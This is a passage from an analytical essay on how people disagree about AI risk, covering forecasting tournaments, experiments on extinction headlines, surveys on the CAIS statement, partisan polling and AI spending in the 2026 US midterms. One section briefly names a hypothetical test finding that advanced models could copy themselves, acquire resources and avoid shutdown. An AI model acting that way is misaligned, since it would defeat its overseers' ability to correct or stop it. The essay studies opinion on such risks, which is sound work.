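| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| At least one of several severe harms from AI in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

Eight weeks of argument barely narrowed the gap between the two groups' estimates. Six of the concerned participants lowered theirs, but three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI seriously after the release of GPT-4. Misunderstanding was probably not the main obstacle to agreement, because both groups summarized their opponents' case well when Rosenberg and colleagues asked for the best arguments on each side.

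People also hold on to their beliefs in disputes about other subjects. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations, about 34% reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported that nobody's had, and about 41% gave answers too complicated to classify.

The groups agreed that AI would probably surpass people at most kinds of thinking this century. They disagreed about how soon it would be far ahead in everything that matters, how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The last row of the table suggests that much of the gap is about timing, although that row also covers milder outcomes, such as a halving of the population or a severe fall in well-being. People who assume that technology always turns out well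 would not forecast a 30% chance of disaster.

Some skeptics who gave low estimates still took the risk seriously. One said that a 1% risk was high, and another argued that governments should respond to a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity in the same way as to a 25% chance. Such participants could support the same policy as people whose estimates were many times higher.

### Which questions might close the gap?

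Rosenberg and colleagues also asked participants to find "cruxes", questions whose answers, due by 2030, would change their minds about the danger. For each candidate question, participants estimated how likely a "yes" was and how likely they would then consider a catastrophe by 2100.

The question whose answer would best narrow the gap was whether METR, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude that the most advanced models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown outside the laboratory. The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median skeptic 1%. Such a finding would raise the median skeptic's estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%.

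Even this question accounts for little of the disagreement. One typical pair, a concerned participant and a skeptic, began 22.7 percentage points apart. A "yes" would raise the concerned participant's estimate of the risk much more than the skeptic's and widen the gap to 30.3 points, while a "no" would narrow it to 19.2. Because a "no" was more likely, Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to leave the pair about 21.5 points apart, a reduction of roughly 5%. Several widely debated questions, such as whether AI would speed up American economic growth by 2030, made no difference to the median member of either group.

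Of the questions that would be answered by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the concerned participants, this was whether prominent alignment researchers would halve their own risk estimates. The answer would not have changed the median skeptic's forecast at all. The skeptics cared most about what superforecasters would think in 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that participants treated their peers' opinions as a sign of new evidence, rather than simply wanting to fit in, but under either explanation a person's forecast depends partly on whom they trust.

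The two groups also differed in how they reasoned about the future. Skeptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned participants gave such arguments more weight and started from the extinctions of large animals that followed humans' arrival on most continents. A person could take either side of these disagreements whether they love or hate technology.

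Forecasts can, in principle, be checked as time passes. In the earlier tournament, superforecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts in 2030. AI systems reached that standard in 2025, ten years before the superforecasters' date and five years before the experts'. But people who forecast the next few years accurately may not do as well on the rest of the century. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* leaves open whether people who predict well over five to eight years hold different views on long-term existential risk.

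### Can a forecast hide an attitude to technology?

The podcast and the collaboration both suggest that the two sides differ more over what AI will do than over what they want. A general attitude to technology could still contribute to the disagreement, because that attitude is partly a belief about what technology does. People can express it as a factual claim or a forecast without mentioning values.

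Anyone who argues from past technology is applying a general view of technology to AI. LeCun does this when he claims that countermeasures have always followed breakthroughs, as did the eight guests who argued that new jobs have made up for those lost to past automation. People dispute whether the comparison is fair. The models would still record a disagreement over such arguments as one about facts, causes or forecasts.

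An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Dora thinks one major technology in 10 leads to catastrophe, and Emil thinks one in 1,000 does. Both study the same evidence about AI and agree that it is three times as likely if AI is heading for catastrophe as if it is not. Dora's odds of catastrophe rise from 1:9 to 3:9, a probability of 25%, while Emil's rise from 1:999 to 3:999, or about 0.3%. They want the same future and read the evidence in the same way, so their general views of technology account for the whole gap, which is nearly as large as the one between the two groups in the collaboration.

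People's feelings about technology may also affect their forecasts. Koçak and colleagues found that guests from industry were less likely than academics to reach pessimistic conclusions, though optimists and pessimists discussing the same topic used much the same mix of premises. Industry guests might like technology more, have money at stake or know different things. An analysis of their stated reasons cannot distinguish between these explanations.

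Koçak and colleagues anticipate the objection that guests leave their values unstated. They reply that their method recovers unstated premises, which made up 42.5% of the value premises they counted. They add that the adversarial collaboration reached the same conclusion after months in which hidden values could have emerged.

The reply answers the objection that the count included only what guests said aloud. It is weaker against the possibility that a prior liking for technology shaped guests' views. The models add a missing premise only when an argument needs one, and the argument that superintelligence will arrive gradually is complete without "and I like technology". The models would therefore not add that feeling, even if it had led a guest to believe the forecast.

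The collaboration was not well suited to finding such differences either. Participants answered its main question with a probability, and two people who disagree only about values should give the same one. The organizers then asked for questions about the future whose answers might change that probability, so forecasts were bound to dominate the responses. They also chose participants for their estimates of the danger rather than their attitudes to technology, and did not recruit either group from campaigners against technology or from accelerationists.

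The choice of podcast debates may have had a similar effect. Arguments about whether AI will kill everyone depend on what AI can do, while general enthusiasm for progress seems more likely to appear in arguments about how fast companies should build AI. Koçak and colleagues did not include the pace of AI development among the three debates they compared, although it was the most common topic on the podcast, with 427 conclusions against 209 for extinction.

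Podcast guests are also a poor guide to the public. Fridman mostly invites people who can talk about AI for hours, and such people are likely to have theories about how it works. A voter with no view on whether superintelligence will arrive gradually may rely much more on a general feeling about technology. Koçak and colleagues describe their speakers as "expert and expert-adjacent", and make no claim about why people argue as they do.

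A better test for a hidden attitude to technology would be to compare each guest's separate conclusions about topics such as extinction, jobs and companionship. If guests who were calm about extinction were no calmer than others about jobs, a general liking for technology would be unlikely to explain both forecasts. The existing scores offer only a hint. The models rated 1,047 conclusions that touched on more than one topic, and gave 174 of them ratings that differed between topics. For example, the roboticist Sergey Levine said that today's AI is too unreliable rather than too capable, which they rated as optimistic about extinction but pessimistic about safety and reliability. The other 83% had the same rating on every topic, as expected if attitudes lay on a single axis, but a single conclusion will usually point in one direction anyway.

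## Can messages and political labels push opinion onto one axis?

Unlike most podcast guests, most voters have not had years to work out their views on AI, and much of what they hear about it comes from headlines, campaign ads and politicians. Those messages could link opinions that have no natural connection, until people's separate views of AI merged into one. They could also separate opinions, if hearing about one danger made people forget the others.

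### Does talk of extinction crowd out other worries?

When the Center for AI Safety ranked extinction risk from AI with pandemics and nuclear war in 2023, some critics objected to the ranking but not to the fear itself. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), published within days on the site of the research group fast.ai, acknowledges that recent progress may have made a rogue AI more likely. But it argues that other AI risks "are as important, and are much more urgent". A stronger complaint is that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does.

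Suppose someone reads several alarming headlines about AI causing human extinction. If worries about AI compete for her attention, she will care less about biased decisions and lost jobs. If the worries rise together, she will care more about those problems too. If the worries are separate, only her concern about extinction will grow.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested these possibilities with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. One group read five headlines about existential threats from AI, each with a short opening text. Another group read about immediate dangers, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic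 but not in tone.

Participants then rated the risks and benefits of AI on up to three measures. "Capability" was how likely AI was to cause a harm or be able to cause it, "likelihood" was how likely the harm was within ten years, and "impact" was how significant it would be if it happened. The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed the average ratings. A dash means the study did not use that measure.

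| Rating | Scale | Study 1 (3,000 people) | Study 2 (3,000) | Study 3 (4,800) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, existential risks | 1–5 | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| Capability, existential risks | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 |
| Capability, immediate risks | 1–5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Capability, immediate risks | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood, immediate risks | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact, immediate risks | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

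Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if the headlines had no effect, three or four of these would probably pass the usual 5% test by chance. After a correction for this, only three effects in the table are clearly significant: the two increases for existential risks on the five-point scale, and the increase of 0.18 for immediate risks in Study 1.

The only sign that worry about extinction reduces worry about immediate harms is the 0.42-point fall in impact ratings in Study 2, which narrowly missed significance after the correction. People in the same study rated immediate harms as more likely, though that result was weaker. The larger Study 3 found a small rise in impact ratings, and its margin of error allows for a fall of only about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. If extinction headlines distract readers from present-day harms, the effect is probably small.

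The results only partly support the idea that worries about different AI risks rise together. In Study 1, the extinction headlines raised ratings of immediate risks about two-thirds as much as ratings of existential risks. In Study 3, the rise in immediate-risk ratings was about half as large as the rise in existential-risk ratings, and it could be due to chance. If worry about AI were a single scale, the two ratings should have risen by similar amounts. Hoes and Gilardi's factor analysis also put existential and immediate risks on different factors, a comparison that was not possible with the Pew or nine-country surveys. Different factors can still be closely related, as they were for support for lethal and nonlethal military AI.

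Ratings of immediate risks could also have risen without worry spreading. Someone who reads and believes that AI might wipe out humanity will think AI is very powerful, and may then think it more capable of taking jobs and perhaps of curing diseases. The clearest increases were in ratings of capability, the measure most open to this explanation. Hoes and Gilardi came to suspect that this measure mixed up likelihood and impact.

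Participants in Study 3 rated existential risks as less likely than immediate ones but rated their impact about the same. The similar impact ratings are puzzling, because human extinction seems far worse than biased software. Many participants may not have pictured everyone dying, or they may have rated bias so high that the ten-point scale left little room to rate extinction higher.

The experiments measured what individuals thought just after reading, but the complaint that long-term risks distract from present ones is often about institutions. A person can worry about both more easily than a legislature can act on both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the findings count against distraction in individuals but leaves open the effects on funding, expertise and regulation. Hoes made a similarly limited claim in a University of Zurich statement, saying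 that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) disputes one version of the institutional complaint, which holds that talk of extinction makes AI sound powerful, attracting investment and so drawing effort away from present-day harms. The paper argues that the order may be the reverse, with ChatGPT attracting the investment and the faster development that followed making people worry about extinction. Even if the talk did increase investment, it argues, someone would still have to explain why investment reduces attention to current harms. This is a fair reply, but it doesn't rule out the simpler possibility that officials with limited time choose one set of risks over the other.

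### Why some people rejected the extinction statement

If attitudes to AI risk lay on a single line from pro- to anti-technology, we would expect most people who rejected the 2023 CAIS statement to like technology. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* examines the reasons people gave for disagreeing. In an earlier survey by the same group, 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. For the follow-up, the group recruited 1,101 Americans online and sorted the written explanations of the 342 who disagreed. One explanation could contain several reasons.

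The most common reason (36%) was that other problems mattered more, and many people named nuclear war, pandemics or climate change. Another 23.4% said AI would not cause extinction, and 21.6% said it was not a threat yet. One person remembered writing a paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, and pointed out that we were still here 39 years later.

Only 8.8%, or about 30 people, mentioned the benefits of AI, the reason closest to liking technology. Some of them did not sound like accelerationists. One wanted people to embrace AI but compared its need for control to that of nuclear weapons, and another thought AI was doing more good than harm "at this current time" and expected to reconsider if that changed. The most enthusiastic person disliked the "fearful/pessimistic approach" and thought people should embrace the technology.

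Some people who rejected the statement disliked AI. "I'm not the biggest fan of AI, but its not that serious," one wrote. Another wanted resources for AI to go to climate change and social movements instead. Younger people were more likely than older people to cite other priorities (43.3% against 27.8%), perhaps because they worry more about the climate. A pollster who counted rejection of the statement as support for technology would misclassify those who dislike AI.

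The wording encouraged this sort of answer. Someone could think AI very dangerous and still object to comparing it to nuclear war, so disagreement with the statement is poor evidence that a person is unworried about AI.

As with the podcast guests, a liking for technology could underlie reasons that don't mention it. Another 8.8% said AI would stay under human control, and smaller numbers said it was incapable of harm or that the fear came from science fiction. Together with the people who mentioned benefits, these groups make up at most 26%. In another survey, Rethink Priorities found that people's views on a pause and on regulation were associated with whether they expected AI to do more good than harm. A general liking for AI can therefore influence policy views even though few people give it as a reason.

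### Doomers, decels and Luddites

Labels make the single axis explicit by treating an opinion about one technology as a trait of the person who holds it. The oldest such label, "Luddite", comes from the English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s. In January 2016 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, gave its annual Luddite Award to "alarmists" who warned of an AI apocalypse, among them Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking.

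The computer scientist Stuart Russell replied in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) that a definition of "Luddite" that included Alan Turing and Bill Gates was strange. He argued that nobody calls a nuclear engineer a Luddite for wanting to keep a chain reaction under control. The label also fits Musk awkwardly, since he builds rockets and later founded an AI company.

"Decel", short for decelerationist, spread on social media in 2023 among accelerationists who called their movement "e/acc". They used it against OpenAI's directors when the board dismissed Sam Altman that November. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later said the board had acted because Altman misled it, not because it wanted slower AI. Vitalik Buterin also responded to the accelerationists in November 2023, borrowing their suffix for his own policy, "d/acc".

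Governments have since taken up the same contrast. At an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to obtain rules that suited it. He was responding to *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, an essay by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Dario Amodei answered a week later by listing policies on which the company and the administration agreed, such as producing more energy for AI.

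Russell, Buterin and Amodei all answered by pointing to technology they support. This reply makes sense only if the audience can imagine someone who likes technology and fears AI. But a campaigner who keeps proving that he loves technology will be less welcome among people who don't.

Researchers use loaded words too. When Hoes announced her results, she wrote that people put current threats ahead of "sci-fi doom". The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* called the phrase obnoxious but accepted the finding, and argued that Hoes's evident dislike of the extinction argument made the result more believable.

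None of these exchanges shows that a label changed a voter's mind. People who keep up with arguments between AI companies and White House advisers mostly have opinions already. A label has to come from a source that everyone else already follows to reach them, usually a political party.

### Have American parties moved apart?

An elite cue is a signal from a party, leader or public figure about which side of an issue their followers should take. Elite cues can link opinions on unrelated issues. For example, a voter with no firm view on AI laws might trust a senator because she opposes new taxes. If she also opposes AI laws, he may come to oppose them too. When enough voters do this, and the other party's voters do the reverse, opinions on taxes will predict opinions on AI in polls.

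Pushing opinion onto one axis takes leaders who send clear and opposite signals. President Trump sent a clear signal in December 2025, when he ordered his administration to sue states that regulate AI and to withhold funds from them. But the following March, Sanders and Schneier (2026) complained in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* that few leaders were taking a strong stand.

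Polls nevertheless show the parties' views of AI changing. The table's Pew figures on concern come from Anderson and Bishop's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025), and those on confidence come from Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). The last two rows come from YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising* (2026) and from a survey of 2,140 adults by the polling center AP-NORC, which Labow describes in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). A positive gap means Democrats are more wary than Republicans.

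| Opinion | Date | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 2023 | 46% | 59% | −13 |
| The same | June 2025 | 51% | 50% | +1 |
| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI well | 2024 | 54% | 70% | −16 |
| The same | February 2026 | 74% | 61% | +13 |
| Little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59% | 60% | −1 |
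| The same | February 2026 | 65% | 53% | +12 |
| AI risks are very serious | September 2026 | 53% | 29% | +24 |
| AI is developing too fast | September 2026 | 76% | 54% | +22 |

On every question that Pew repeated, Democrats have become either warier of AI than Republicans or equally wary. This reverses an older pattern. In the first study of *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, a 2021 paper, 400 online workers read about what AI could do and the risks it brought, and the more conservative participants were more averse to it. A stable difference between the parties in how much they like technology could hardly explain a gap in 2021 and the opposite gap in 2026.

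The reversal on government regulation probably reflects views of the regulator much more than views of AI. The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican in January 2025, and supporters of each party tend to trust the government more when their own side runs it. In March 2025, 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively and 36% trusted the United States, while the figures for Republicans were almost exactly reversed.

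Distrust of companies is a better measure, and again politics seems to matter more than technology. In Axios's 2026 poll of corporate reputations, OpenAI scored 12 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats, up from 1 point in 2024 (Axios 2026). For Anthropic, which makes very similar products, the gap was 1 point. Anthropic had angered the Trump administration by refusing to allow the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. If Democrats had simply turned against AI, we would expect them to have marked both companies down.

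Axios suggests that Trump's embrace of AI may be reassuring some Republicans, which would be an example of an elite cue. It also offers an explanation that doesn't involve cues, which is that young voters lean left and are the most likely to fear that AI will take entry-level jobs. Answering the question would require an experiment in which some people, but not others, learn their party's position on AI before giving their own.

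Democrats also use AI more. Bloom and Makridis (2026), in *The Politics of AI*, found that 27.8% of employed Democrats used it at work at least weekly in late 2025, against 22.5% of Republicans. The difference disappeared once they accounted for education, industry and occupation, so it is weak evidence that Democrats are more enthusiastic about AI. Even so, Democrats use AI more while thinking worse of where it is going, which makes it hard to rank the two parties from pro- to anti-technology.

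In the AP-NORC survey, similar shares of Democrats and Republicans thought the government's approach to AI should give high priority to human control, protecting American workers and promoting innovation. They disagreed more about the environment and competition with other countries, subjects that had divided them long before ChatGPT. This is what we would expect if voters were fitting AI into disagreements they already had, whereas a split over technology itself should have divided them most on innovation.

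Neither party has made AI its own issue. In the same survey, 23% trusted Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted Republicans more, and 39% said neither could do a good job. Republicans had a small edge in a *New York Times*/Siena poll from the same month (Rothschild, 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*).

### Who spent what in the 2026 midterms

*Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that super PACs spent $79 million on AI in 68 House and Senate races. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The money came from two rival networks. One of them, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single national standard. Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife gave another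 $25 million.

Public First wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that its donors include Amodei, who gave $1 million, and that Anthropic has given millions more to an associated nonprofit on condition that none of the money goes to elections. The most expensive campaign fight over AI was therefore between two groups of people who build or finance it. Nearly all the big donors would be at the same end of a line from pro- to anti-technology.

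Each network has one arm that backs Democrats and another that backs Republicans. The table gives their spending in some of the closest contests.

| Contest | Leading the Future | Public First | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | More than $8.1 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for Bores | Micah Lasher |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican), with an allied group | – | Annie Andrews (Democrat) |
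| Nebraska, Senate | – | $0.27 million for Pete Ricketts (Republican) | Ricketts |
| Florida 25th District | $0.26 million for Jared Moskowitz (Democrat) | $0.86 million for Scott Singer (Republican) | Moskowitz |
| Montana 1st District | $0.59 million for Aaron Flint (Republican) | – | Sam Forstag (Democrat) |

In Florida, the donor network that wants light regulation backed the Democrat, and the one that wants safeguards backed the Republican. That would make no sense if one party already supported AI and the other opposed it. The donors were evidently trying to prevent such a split, since a network with allies in only one party loses its influence whenever that party is out of power.

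The two networks spent $50.7 million in primaries, more than two-fifths of it on Bores, who co-wrote New York's law on the safety of advanced AI. Leading the Future could count his defeat as a success, but it is weak evidence of what voters thought about AI safety, because Lasher had also campaigned on the issue, as Stan (2026) notes in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

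After the general election, Public First called the results a "crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. But most Republicans funded by either network lost, including Singer, so the results may reflect a strong election for Democrats more than voters' views on AI policy. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Voters rejected data centers, the large buildings of computers that run AI, in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Andrews nicknamed her opponent "Data Center Darline" and won. According to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026), anger about data centers helped Democrats take control of Congress.

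A vote against a data center is hard to interpret. A resident may be worried about her electricity bill, the noise, her job or an AI catastrophe. She may equally well dislike any large building near her home, in which case her vote has more to do with housing politics than with AI. Proponents of the single-axis view would expect these objections to overlap. They would also expect towns that rejected data centers to have turned down apartments and power plants more often than other towns did, which anyone with the local records could check.

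### One coalition or several?

Opposition to data centers crosses party lines among politicians. According to an article on techyes, the monitoring group Data Center Watch found that 55% of the politicians who had publicly opposed large projects were Republicans and 45% were Democrats. Support for AI regulation also crosses party lines, at least in general terms. AIPI's *New Polling*, from an institute that campaigns for AI rules, found 81% support for "guardrails" both in competitive House districts and in states with close Senate races. That figure overstates support for regulation, because "guardrails" is a pleasant word and the alternative was no regulation. A question about licensing or a pause would divide people more.

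These are signs that opinion has not settled on one axis, but groups with different complaints can also merge. When Rick Claypool of the watchdog Public Citizen explained to Sledge why the industry had misjudged the public, he listed the data center buildout, AI systems "that no one asked for", the automation of jobs, and the possibility that AI will "maybe kill us all". Different people might hold these four complaints for different reasons, but he described them as one public mood. Voters who often hear the complaints together may come to share all of them.

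People who fear extinction from AI have a reason to push opinion onto one axis. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that warnings about extinction have not produced a lasting movement, while messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raise concern. Some of the researchers work for organizations that want to mobilize the public, and they were looking for messages that would do so. A campaigner who took their advice would talk about jobs to win limits on superintelligence, and her listeners could not tell her apart from someone who cared only about jobs.

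So far the parties have tied opinions together only loosely. On a bell curve, the gaps of 22 and 24 points from September 2026 are each about 0.6 standard deviations. If the two parties were the same size, and the pace of AI and the seriousness of its risks were otherwise unrelated in voters' minds, party loyalty alone would produce a correlation of about

(0.3 × 0.3) / (1 + 0.3²) = 0.08,

which accounts for less than 1% of the variance. For party loyalty alone to produce a correlation of 0.5, about 84% of one party and 16% of the other would have to give each answer. Americans do divide about that sharply over some presidents, but a majority of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast.

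The midterms could still widen the gap. Democrats have learned that they can win by attacking data centers, and Republicans have a president committed to AI. But 54% of Republicans think AI is moving too fast, which gives their politicians a reason to break with him.

If a single axis does form, it may divide supporters of AI companies from opponents, regardless of their views on other technology. A pollster could test this by asking the same people every year about data centers, extinction from AI, and vaccines. If the idea is right, answers about data centers would come to predict answers about extinction but not about vaccines.
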